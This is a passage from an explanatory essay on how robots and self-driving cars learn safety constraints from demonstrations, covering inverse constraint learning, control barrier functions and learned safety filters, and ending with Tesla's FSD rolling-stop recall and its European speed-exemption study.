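What the second version does improve is the problem of forbidding too much. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but paid a cost for doing so. From demonstrations of one task, the algorithm learned walls that didn't exist and that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them failed too. When the algorithm learned a single constraint from all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the real maze. Yang and Sibai use this version of the game to train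 their safety filter. (In such a filter, the learned constraint may mark the states from which failure is already unavoidable rather than the failure itself, as Qadri and colleagues argue.)

### Soft constraints

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2023) also describes a method for learning soft constraints, which limit only the average. Under a soft limit of 3 units of energy, a demonstrator who uses 2 units in nine runs and 12 in the tenth complies, because the average is exactly 3. Soft constraints suit a noisy world, in which almost nobody stays within a limit every time, but they also mean the algorithm can count occasional large violations as part of compliance.

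Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm fixes the budget in advance and learns only the cost function. It repeatedly finds the most rewarding policy within the current constraint, then raises the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrators' cost within the budget. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, including that no other policy earns exactly the same reward as the demonstrators, this process ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the demonstrators' policy. The practical version of the algorithm lacks this guarantee, but it still converged in their experiments.

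Fixing the budget before training does not let the engineer decide how much risk to allow, because the algorithm can scale the costs to match. If the engineer halves the budget from 0.1 to 0.05, the algorithm can halve the cost of the shortcut from 1 to 0.5, and the robot still takes the shortcut in 10% of runs. Lowering the budget makes the robot safer only if the engineer does it after the algorithm has learned the cost function.

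Gaurav and colleagues need demonstrators who are close to optimal. Otherwise, they expect the algorithm to find some other constraint under which the demonstrations would have been optimal. An operator who takes the long way around out of habit would then teach the robot that the short way is forbidden. Gaurav and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of real highway traffic, where nobody knows the true constraint. They judged the result partly by whether it gave a low cost to the speeds and gaps at which people had driven, "since they are acceptable states", which makes ordinary driving a standard of safety.

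### When the demonstrators break the rules

Researchers can check whether an algorithm has found the right constraint only if they already know that constraint. They don't know it for human drivers, so Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) used artificial demonstrators in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots to obey a known limit, such as not moving more than a certain distance backward, and threw out any run that broke it. They then tested whether four algorithms could learn the limit from the remaining runs.

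Although these demonstrators never broke the true limit, the robots that learned from them sometimes did, and how often varied by task. Liu and colleagues' own method learns a range of plausible constraints instead of one and requires the robot to satisfy them all. Robots trained this way broke the true limit in none of the test runs on one task but in 59% on another. Robots trained with a rival algorithm broke it in every run on one task and in none on three others.

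Liu and colleagues then made the demonstrators occasionally take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded runs contained a violation. As violations became more common, the learners broke the limit more often and collected less reward while staying within it. An algorithm that trains a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from other runs did especially badly, as did one adapted from imitation learning. The method that did best, though it too got much worse at 80%, scores each action between 0 and 1 instead of just allowing or forbidding it, so one violation doesn't eliminate a constraint. Liu and colleagues took this approach from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood.

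Random violations are probably easier to handle than habitual corner-cutting, because they are scattered and many gain the demonstrator nothing, so they don't form a pattern. People repeatedly cut corners where it saves time, so the shortcut looks permitted to an algorithm that infers constraints from the rewarding behavior people avoid. The benchmark did not test this kind of violation.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes two problems with scoring steps between 0 and 1. The usual method multiplies the scores of all the steps in a run. A run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 gets only 0.37 overall, and a single unfamiliar step can give an otherwise good run a low score, so the robot may become very cautious. Yet an action that scores about 0.5, which means that the algorithm cannot tell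 whether it is safe, can still be chosen if the reward is large enough. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead judge each step separately and keep the estimated value of an unfamiliar action below that of the closest demonstrated one, which encourages the robot to return to familiar situations. But they treat those situations as "known to be safe", so the assumption about the demonstrators is the same as in 2019.

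### Why not learn a reward instead?

Learning a constraint would be unnecessary if a simpler method worked as well. An algorithm could leave out the budget and adjust the reward until the demonstrators' behavior is the best available, for instance by subtracting 5 from the value of the shortcut. Earlier experiments had found that this works about as well as learning a constraint. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches mathematically in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

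Adjusting the reward needs less data than learning a constraint. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger for learning a constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000. Because these are upper bounds, the difference in practice may be much smaller.

A constraint is more useful than an adjusted reward when the robot moves somewhere else. An adjusted reward, like a fixed penalty on the towpath, stops working once the rewards change enough, but a cost function with a budget of zero still holds. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost function preserves safety in critical regions that the old and new environments share, whereas changes in rewards or in how the world responds can cancel out an adjusted reward.

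Yue and colleagues assume in their proof that the demonstrators were optimal. They conclude that if the demonstrators never took an action that would have earned them more, it must violate the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrators could have done better. By this reasoning, an opportunity that the demonstrators overlooked or avoided out of needless fear becomes prohibited.

If an action would have earned the demonstrators no extra reward and they never took it, the cost function gives it no more expected cost than their own behavior, however dangerous it is. For example, the algorithm would learn no cost for a slippery towpath that leads nowhere, so the constraint would not keep the robot off it if a delivery there later earned a reward.

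### Better runs that nobody made

Most of these methods require information about how a robot would act if it were optimized only for reward, and they often get it by running such a robot. This is harmless in a simulator but can be harmful beside a real canal. Zhang and colleagues propose Counterfactual KKT, a method that learns a constraint from safe demonstrations alone.

The algorithm first uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, 24 steps in the main experiments, varies the controls at random, and predicts what would have happened. If a variation would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the algorithm treats it as unsafe without the robot having to carry it out.

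The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the best solution to a problem with limits. Roughly, if people could earn more by going slightly further and don't, they must be at a limit. If operators always stay half a meter from the canal although driving closer would be quicker, the conditions imply a limit of half a meter, even if the bank starts to crumble a meter from the edge.

A short proof supports treating runs that outperform the demonstrator as unsafe. If the demonstrator was safe and did as well as anyone safely could, and the predictions are exact, a run that does better must break the constraint somewhere. Zhang and colleagues say they don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, and use the rule as an approximation.

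It works well in simulation. In four mazes with hidden obstacles, they compared the learned unsafe area with the true one by dividing the overlap by the total area that the two cover. Counterfactual KKT scored 0.707 on average, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from 7,000 steps of less careful behavior. They then tested five simulated robots and counted how many steps out of 1,000 broke the true limit:

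| Simulated robot | What the limit restricts | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from about 35% to 97%. But the demonstrators stayed within the limits, so all five robots were still less safe than the behavior they learned from. Some of the difference may come from the last stage of training, when the robots also learned from riskier runs after the algorithm had filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe.

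The results also suggest that the method depends heavily on near-optimal demonstrations. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues gave the algorithm the form of the limit and had it estimate one number from a single demonstration. The true boundary was at −3 for both the half-cheetah and one of the ants. The algorithm estimated −2.98 for the half-cheetah but −2.05 for the ant, which would keep the ant out of a large area that was safe. The ant's demonstration was also further from meeting the conditions for an optimum than the half-cheetah's.

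Knowing what the demonstrators wanted matters just as much. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's approximation, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per 1,000, well above the figure for ICSDICE. Training the network to match both the reward's value and how it changes lowered them to 51.1. This helped much less on the ant with limited joint speeds, which still had 67 violations, compared with about 15 under the true reward.

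Unsafe demonstrators would be harder to correct for. The algorithm penalizes any constraint that marks a demonstrated step as a violation. If the operators sometimes take a risky shortcut, those runs count as evidence that the shortcut is safe, while the predicted variations of their other runs count as evidence that it is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues did not test the algorithm on such mixed demonstrations.

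## How a learned safety filter depends on its demonstrators' skill

A safety filter enforces a learned limit while the robot is working. It has to step in early enough for the robot to stop or turn away. How early depends on the robot's brakes and steering, but demonstrations show only how late the demonstrators could brake or turn, given their own skill and machine. A filter trained on those demonstrations may step in too late for a robot that brakes worse than the demonstrators did, and earlier than necessary for one that brakes better.

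### The test and the fallback

When another controller proposes an action, the filter predicts the state that would follow and tests it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use this rule:

action = the proposed action if V(z′) > m, and the fallback action if V(z′) ≤ m

Here z′ is the predicted next state and m is a small margin. V measures how close the robot would come to failure from z′ if it did everything it could to avoid failing. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. For example, V may be negative for a robot rolling toward a canal while the robot is still a meter from the water.

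A filter of this kind does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, which can ruin the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm picking up a bag, where the filter prevents a spill but also stops the lift. Part of the problem is that the filter's measure of failure comes from a classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe. The classifier's score hardly changes until failure is close, so it can't be used to compare the safety of two actions before then.

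A control barrier function, the full name for the score B that reaches zero at the edge of the safe region, allows a more gradual response. In every state, at least one action available to the robot must satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −kB

where dB/dt is how fast B changes under that action and k is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces kB with any steadily increasing function of B that is zero when B is.) At the edge, where B is zero, it may not fall at all. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. A robot that starts inside the safe region and always obeys the inequality stays inside.

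A barrier function is valid only if a suitable action exists. Distance to the canal is a valid barrier function for a robot that can stop instantly, but not for one that needs two meters to stop, because that robot can reach the edge too fast for any action to keep it out of the water.

### The states from which failure is unavoidable

For the delivery robot, the failure set consists of the states in which it is already in the canal. The backward reachable tube contains these states and also those in which the robot is not yet in the canal but can no longer avoid going in.

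It would be natural to expect inverse constraint learning to recover the failure set. Qadri and colleagues show that under ideal conditions it recovers the tube instead. They imagine two demonstrators who both want as much reward as possible. One refuses to enter the failure set and the other refuses to enter the tube. Qadri and colleagues prove in two steps that both have the same best policies:

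1. Take a best policy for the demonstrator who avoids only the failure set. If it ever entered the tube, it would go on to fail, because that is what being in the tube means. It never fails, so it never enters the tube, and it obeys the other demonstrator's stricter rule too.
2. Take a best policy for the demonstrator who avoids the whole tube. The failure set is part of the tube, so this policy never fails, and it obeys the looser rule too.

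Both demonstrators can choose from the same policies, so neither can earn more reward than the other. Recordings of a driver who tries only to avoid hitting a tree therefore look the same as recordings of one who avoids every state in which hitting the tree has become inevitable.

The algorithm ends up with the larger set because of how it compares the demonstrators with a policy that ignores safety. In the idealized version, it gives each state s the score

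c(s) = log( ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ₀(s) is how often the policy that ignores safety visits s, and ρ_E(s) is how often the demonstrators do. The demonstrators never visit the tube, so every state in it has an infinite score. If they visit every other state at least occasionally, all the other scores are finite, and the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, and the safe states they miss also get an infinite score, so the filter has the familiar problem of forbidding too much.

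The proof's first step, that anyone who enters the tube will fail, is not always true, and this weakness matters more for safety. Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst case, so it includes every state from which a gust of wind or some other disturbance could make failure unavoidable. Disturbances are rarely that bad. If a car ahead might brake hard at any time, someone who follows ten meters behind it on a highway is inside the tube, but may drive like that for years without a crash. Recordings without collisions can therefore pass through the tube, and an algorithm that learns from them will treat tailgating as safe.

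Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. Both had a nominal speed of 0.6. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while both limits were 0.7 for the sluggish car. A software driver that knew the obstacle's location provided about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starting points and goals. Qadri and colleagues then ran Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint, and compared the resulting constraint with the true tube, which they computed separately on a grid of eight million points.

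The tube and the learned set were both hardly larger than the obstacle for the agile car, and both were clearly larger for the sluggish one. The learned sets matched the tubes only approximately, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to places the demonstrations didn't cover. They think the difference between the failure set and the tube had gone unnoticed because earlier experiments often used agile robots, for which the two are nearly the same.

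### A limit learned on another car's brakes

A car traveling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 meters and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. If an obstacle blocks the road, the tube at that speed begins 25 meters before the obstacle for the first car and 50 meters before it for the second.

Suppose a company learns the limit from the car with strong brakes and installs it in the car with weak ones. If the filter overrides the driver only at the edge of the learned set, it starts braking 25 meters from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Transferring the limit the other way is safe, but the car with strong brakes has to start slowing down 50 meters away, although 25 would be enough.

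The barrier function shows what goes wrong. For the car with strong brakes, a natural choice is

B = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle and a is 8 m/s². This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking, d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and the inequality holds even at the edge. In the car with weak brakes, d still shrinks at 20 m/s, but v²/(2a) shrinks at only half that rate. B therefore falls by 10 meters per second even with the pedal to the floor. At the edge no available action satisfies the inequality, so B is not a valid barrier function for this car.

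Qadri and colleagues are less worried about moving a limit to a less agile machine, because they assume that the new machine plans ahead with a correct model of how it moves in response to its controls. The car with weak brakes would correctly work out that it must start braking at 50 meters to stay out of the learned set until it stops. They point out that such a plan may be more cautious than necessary in more complicated situations. Planning doesn't help the car with strong brakes, because the states between 25 and 50 meters are already forbidden.

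The same problem can arise between two drivers of the same car. Suppose a nervous driver has brakes capable of 8 m/s² but never uses more than 4. The recordings will show the driver always starting to brake at least 50 meters away, just as they would for a skilled driver in the car with weak brakes. If a shorter stop would have saved time, the algorithm will classify the states closer to the obstacle as forbidden. If a skilled driver uses the full 8 m/s², the algorithm will learn a limit of 25 meters, which is dangerous for any robot that can't brake as hard.

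One remedy Qadri and colleagues suggest for future work is to collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learn a limit from each, and forbid only the states that every machine avoided. With enough variety among the machines, those states should be close to the failure set, and each new machine could use them to compute its own tube.

### Learning the barrier function from demonstrations

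Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, believed they were the first to learn barrier functions from data with a proof of safety. They assume the designers know the machine's dynamics. Their method draws a small ball around each recorded state, and together the balls form the region the filter will treat as known. It surrounds this region with a thin layer of artificial states, where the barrier function B must be negative. At each recorded state, the expert's own action must satisfy the barrier inequality with a margin. If the recordings are dense enough and B is smooth enough, the inequality also holds between the recorded states.

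The proof therefore treats the expert's action as evidence that a way out of danger exists. Robey and colleagues advise that demonstrations show how to move away from danger, which is easier in a machine with powerful controls. A driver who always stays in the middle of the road, for example, never demonstrates how to get back from the edge.

The method was tested on two simulated aircraft flying toward each other. One filter learned from an automatic controller that started from 400 different positions, and another learned from people steering both aircraft in a web-based simulator. Both filters kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. They were safe in this test but more cautious than necessary. A barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand let the aircraft pass closer together.

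Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the idea to a simulated car that relies on a camera. Their method, ROCBF, needs bounds on the errors in its models of the car and the camera. It labels the outermost states in the recordings unsafe instead of creating artificial states around the data, even though a demonstrator may have passed through those outermost states without trouble.

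*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety filter that does not need a model of the robot in advance. The filter tries to keep the robot "in distribution", meaning in situations like those in the recorded demonstrations. It learns from camera images how the robot moves and which actions the demonstrators tended to take. During training, it picks actions that the demonstrators would rarely have taken, predicts where each would lead one step later, and labels the resulting situation unsafe. The paper describes the concept of safety as "only linked to the demonstrator's subjectivity".

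Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter in two simulations. In one, a robot crossed a room with a square obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car went around a square corridor under a controller that always drove straight ahead. They compared their filter with one that rejects unusual actions and one that rejects actions for which several models predict different results. The table gives the percentage of time spent in a collision (or, for the robot, with its center outside the room). For the other two filters, it shows the best of three settings.

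| | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.7 | 81.0 |
| In-distribution filter | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Rejects unusual actions | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Rejects results that models disagree about | 42.9 | 78.6 |

The in-distribution filter also changed the controller's commands less than the filter that rejects unusual actions. The sum of squared changes was about 40% lower in the room and 60% lower in the corridor. Castañeda and colleagues caution that their training checks the barrier conditions only at individual points, so it can't guarantee that the robot will stay in familiar states.

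The demonstrators in the room were robots moving at random, and Castañeda and colleagues kept only the runs without a collision. This filter doesn't need demonstrators who are good at the task, although inverse constraint learning usually does. It does need them to avoid every state from which a collision is inevitable, even if the recording stops before the crash. For the car, Castañeda and colleagues collected the recordings by hand to make sure they contained no such states.

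Yang and Sibai tested their filter, ICL-CBF, which compares the demonstrations with a controller that ignores safety, on four simulated tasks. They set it against ROCBF, the in-distribution filter and a filter that learned from the true safety labels. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of runs that ended in failure and the second is the percentage that reached the goal:

| Task | ROCBF | ICL-CBF | True labels |
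|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly, round obstacle | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car that can steer but not brake, square obstacle | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor drone recovering close to the ground | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The in-distribution filter failed in 2.8% of the pendulum runs and 65.7% of the drone runs. Yang and Sibai think the filter does badly in simple systems with dense recordings, because the states it labels unsafe lie right next to ones the demonstrators visited.

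ICL-CBF was by far the best of the three filters that had to infer the limit, but the drone still hit the ground in 17.1% of runs. With true labels it did so in about 1.5%, so most of those crashes probably came from mistakes in the inferred limit. Removing a shortcut that Yang and Sibai used to speed up training reduced the rate from 17.1% to 9.3%.

These conditions were favorable because the demonstrators were computer programs with barrier functions of their own, and they followed the same controller that the filter later supervised. Yang and Sibai also had to set a threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. Performance depended heavily on this threshold, and they used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different tasks. They suggest trying several and keeping the one that does best on validation data. But that requires already knowing what counts as a failure, such as a collision, and for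 a danger like tailgating, the demonstrations were supposed to reveal that.

### Safe but unfamiliar, dangerous but familiar

All these filters use familiarity as a substitute for safety to some degree, so they may veto a safe action because no demonstrator did anything like it, or allow a dangerous one because it resembles what the demonstrators did.

Vetoes of safe actions are easier to notice, because the robot stops completing its tasks. ROCBF's robot never hit the round obstacle but reached its goal in fewer than one run in ten. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, saw a similar pattern in a real robot car that learned from recordings of positions alone. They tested two existing learning methods with and without a barrier function, running each version 20 times among obstacles. Without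 the barrier function, the car collided in ten runs with the first method and six with the second, and never reached the goal. With it, the car never collided, but reached the goal in only one run with the first method and 13 with the second. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can suppress safe behavior if the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

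Staying close to the demonstrations can also help. Ahmed and colleagues used their filter to keep a real robot arm in positions where the scene resembled those in its policy's demonstrations. In an uncluttered scene, one policy's success rate rose from about 60% to 86%. Their "execution guarantee" is that a policy will do as well as it has been seen to do under conditions like the demonstrations, so a policy that has succeeded at most six times in ten could still fail four times in ten.

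Seo and colleagues use a learned model to predict what will happen next, and treat a prediction as a failure if several versions of the model disagree about it by more than a set threshold. The threshold determines how much unfamiliarity the filter tolerates. In one simulation without this check, the training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain dangerous area, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place on the other side.

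A strict threshold produces needless vetoes, and a loose one lets real hazards through. Seo and colleagues set their threshold with recordings they had kept out of training, so that familiar situations pass with a probability the designer chooses. This limits needless vetoes in those situations, but not how often the filter allows something dangerous, because they had no examples of the unknown hazards to calibrate the threshold with.

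Dangerous but familiar actions are harder to detect. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The car's position and direction were not unusual, so the different versions of the model still made similar predictions, all of them wrong. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty score stayed low throughout the zone. Their filter and two others reacted too late, and the car crashed.

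Cao and Bansal's own filter compares what the model predicted a moment ago with what the camera shows now. The larger the gap, the wider the range of possible states it covers, and it evaluates the proposed action by the worst of them. It detected the slippery zone and steered the car away in time. In their simulated and hardware tests, Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures with it than with the earlier filters.

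Practice beyond the demonstrations can help too. In one of Vishwakarma and colleagues' simulations, some demonstrated routes ran through places where walls now stood. The robot had a map of its surroundings and had practiced with randomly placed walls. Its barrier function rejected the blocked parts of those routes.

Cao and Bansal's filter will not react to a bad habit that the robot shares with its demonstrators. If drivers tailgate in the recordings and the robot tailgates in the same way, the model's predictions will be accurate, so the filter will have no prediction error to react to. Vishwakarma and colleagues say that developers could add unsafe demonstrations to the set of unsafe examples, but they did not try this, and someone would first have to recognize that the demonstrations were unsafe.

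Even when the filter detects a change, it does so only after the car has begun to behave differently. A car traveling at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 meters to stop. If the filter detects the reduced braking only 40 meters from an obstacle, the car will hit the obstacle unless it can steer around it.

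## Cars that learn from human drivers

Driving is the best-documented public case of machines that learn from people, because regulators make companies explain how their cars behave. But a car's risky behavior may come from its engineers or from the drivers in its training data. A car may roll through a stop sign because it was programmed to or because those drivers did, and an observer can't tell which. Engineers can delete programmed behavior from the code, but they have to train the car out of learned behavior.

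### Two kinds of rolling stop

In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States over a feature called the rolling stop. The cars had a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the feature let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. It did so only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and removed it with a software update.

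Tesla's engineers probably got the idea of rolling through stop signs from human drivers, but they decided when the car would do it and wrote down the conditions, which NHTSA could read and object to. The feature may have been more careful than most people who roll through a stop sign, since it checked for other road users every time.

Tesla then replaced most of this code with an "end-to-end" system. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) describes it as one large machine learning model that turns sensor data into control signals. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated an early version in a livestream in August 2023. He said that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and the new one had almost none (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). The new system had no code for stopping at a stop sign or leaving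 room for cyclists, and had learned instead from videos of people driving.

At one intersection the car slowed down for a stop sign but didn't halt, and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car, said that in the data Tesla had analyzed, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system artificially to obey the signs because regulators insisted. If the system had learned only from human examples, it presumably wouldn't have stopped, since 99.5% of the drivers didn't.

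The 0.5% figure doesn't explain why people roll through. Some drivers have looked both ways and seen that the intersection is empty, while others haven't looked and are usually lucky. Video from the car's outward-facing cameras can be the same in both cases, so a network trained on it copies the roll without learning what the driver checked first. The network can watch every direction at once, which no human driver can do. Whether it uses that view to decide when rolling is safe depends on whether the drivers' behavior also depended on what the view shows.

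### What choosing better drivers can change

According to Kothari, Musk also stressed in the livestream that the car needs good examples to learn from, and that adding more mediocre ones doesn't make it drive better. Learning only from good drivers is a natural remedy for bad habits, but how well it works depends on the habit.

Suppose a company has recordings of a million approaches to stop signs, and 5,000 of them, or 0.5%, end in a full stop. It keeps only the recordings from the best tenth of its drivers, judged by how smoothly they drive and how rarely they brake hard, which leaves 100,000 approaches. If these drivers stop fully as often as everyone else, 500 of those approaches end in a full stop, still 0.5%. If they stop fully four times as often, 2,000 do, and the car rolls through in the other 98%. In both cases, a car driven by a network that copies the most common behavior in its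 data will roll through.

Choosing good drivers helps with faults that only some drivers have, such as harsh braking or drifting out of the lane, but it does little about habits that almost everyone shares.

The company could choose clips instead of drivers and keep only the 5,000 full stops. Every example would then be lawful, but the standard would come from the traffic code used to pick the clips rather than from the drivers. People are also most likely to stop completely when another car is crossing in front of them. If that happened in nearly all 5,000 clips, the network may learn to stop for crossing cars and keep rolling through empty intersections. The company couldn't fix this by choosing different clips, because hardly any would show a full stop at an empty intersection.

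Training data can come from paid drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's safety submission to European regulators, covers nearly 2 million miles of what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" driving in Europe, in which trained operators drive by hand to create high-quality training data. Such drivers can be told to stop at every stop sign. The risk tolerance the car learns then depends more on their instructions, and on which dangers their instructors overlooked, than on what ordinary drivers do.

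Tesla's submission also gives some idea of how well the system had learned to stop. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's test drivers repeatedly took it along fixed routes in six European cities, none of which it had trained on. It passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop sign tests, or 92.9%, compared with 99.2% at intersections and 99.7% at crosswalks. Its pass rate was lower only for keeping out of bus lanes. Tesla counted none of the failures as safety-critical.

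Tesla counted a failure only when the safety driver took over. These drivers were supposed to intervene to prevent traffic violations as well as danger, so the pass rate depends on what they considered a violation. A driver who regards a slow roll at an empty intersection as normal might not intervene, and the car would pass. If the drivers took over whenever the car failed to stop completely, it did far better than the human drivers in Elluswamy's figure, and the result is strong evidence that extra training can override a nearly universal habit.

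### Why Tesla asked to exceed the speed limit

A car needs approval before it can be sold in the European Union, and FSD does not meet all the requirements of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems. Under Article 39 of the EU's approval law, a country may provisionally approve a new technology that does not meet existing requirements if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as one that does. The other member states then vote on whether to allow it across the EU.

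Tesla writes in its submission that the neural network at the core of FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It says that safe following distances and compliance with traffic rules emerge from this learning. Tesla argues that FSD doesn't fit regulations written for systems that follow fixed rules, and asks for five exemptions. The fifth would let the system raise its maximum speed above the detected limit "in certain cases", so that it can drive at a speed appropriate to the surrounding traffic.

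In June, Claims Journal (2026) described two functions that affect the car's speed. Contextual Max Speed adjusts it to the flow of traffic. Speed Offset is an engineered setting that lets the driver choose a margin above the legal limit, initially up to 50%. The system still adapts its speed to the situation within that margin, so a driver who selects 50% will not necessarily travel 50% over the limit.

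Tesla's simplest argument is that the system sometimes gets the speed limit wrong. Suppose it misses the sign at the end of roadworks and still registers a limit of 50 km/h where the actual limit is 100. Staying at 50 would be dangerous because faster cars would keep coming up from behind. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, gives such errors as the main justification for the offset and says that contextual speed is also meant for cases where the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

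Tesla also told Traficom that a car driving strictly at the speed limit could disrupt traffic when the drivers around it are speeding. Other drivers may tailgate it or overtake where they shouldn't. This argument is more controversial than the one about errors because it could hold even if the car has read every sign correctly.

Tesla also says that some current restrictions prevent the car from taking "intuitive and safe actions" and make the system so much less useful and comfortable that people will not adopt it. If FSD prevents enough crashes, a feature that attracts more users could save lives even if it adds some risk. Tesla's submission includes crash statistics in support of this, but they compare driving with and without FSD, so they don't measure how much the speed functions affect safety.

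Finally, a human driver remains responsible, and can break the speed limit in any car. In the same June article, an Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved FSD because the driver has ultimate responsibility. The driver's responsibility is a reasonable basis for assigning blame after a crash. But relying on it to limit risk lets the buyer decide how much risk is acceptable, even though much of that risk falls on pedestrians and cyclists who had no part in the choice.

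### The standard in Tesla's speed study

Tesla supported its fifth request with a study of 708 driving samples from its European test fleet. It chose them at random from those in which the system had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was traveling in the same direction ahead of it or behind it. Tesla then compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one.

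It left out 28 samples in which the Tesla or the median vehicle was moving at less than 25 km/h. In 668 of the remaining 680, or 98%, the Tesla drove at or below the median speed. In the other 12, it drove slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. Tesla concludes that the system corrects for wrongly detected limits "without introducing excessive speeding behaviour".

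The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from comparing the cars' speeds. In all 668 samples the Tesla was above the detected limit and no faster than the median vehicle, so the median vehicle was above the detected limit too. The system may have misread the limit while everybody drove lawfully, or it may have read the limit correctly while most of the traffic was speeding. Checking the detected limit against the actual sign in each sample could show which happened.

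The second half depends on what counts as excessive. A reference population is the group of people, or the idealized agent, whose behavior serves as the standard of safety. Tesla measures the car against the vehicles around it, so the surrounding drivers are the reference population. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and five nearby cars are doing 54, 56, 58, 61 and 65. The median is 58, so a Tesla doing 57 counts as a success. If everyone drives 5 km/h faster next year, a Tesla doing 62 will count as an equal success.

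Comparing the car with a different group of drivers would change the conclusion. Drivers who keep to the detected limit would have been slower than the Tesla in all 708 samples, because Tesla selected only samples in which the car exceeded that limit. The careful and competent driver whom some laws take as their standard would also have been slower, if the detected limits were correct and such a driver obeys speed limits. The approval procedure uses a different standard, which is safety equivalent to that of the existing requirements. Evidence that a car fits in with traffic doesn't show that it meets this standard unless the traffic is that safe.

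The study's design also makes a good result easier to achieve. With only one other vehicle nearby, the median speed and the fastest speed are both that vehicle's speed. If it is directly ahead, the Tesla can't drive faster for long without hitting it or changing lanes. The study includes no empty roads, where a car could speed with nothing ahead to slow it. Because every sample had to show the car above the detected limit, the study can't show how often the car exceeds that limit.

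Still, a car that stays at or below the median speed is no faster than about half the drivers around it, so Tesla did not simply copy the fastest ones. If the main danger is driving much faster than other traffic, the study suggests that the system largely avoids it. But that does not reassure someone crossing the street, because a speeding car needs the same distance to stop whether or not the cars around it are speeding too.

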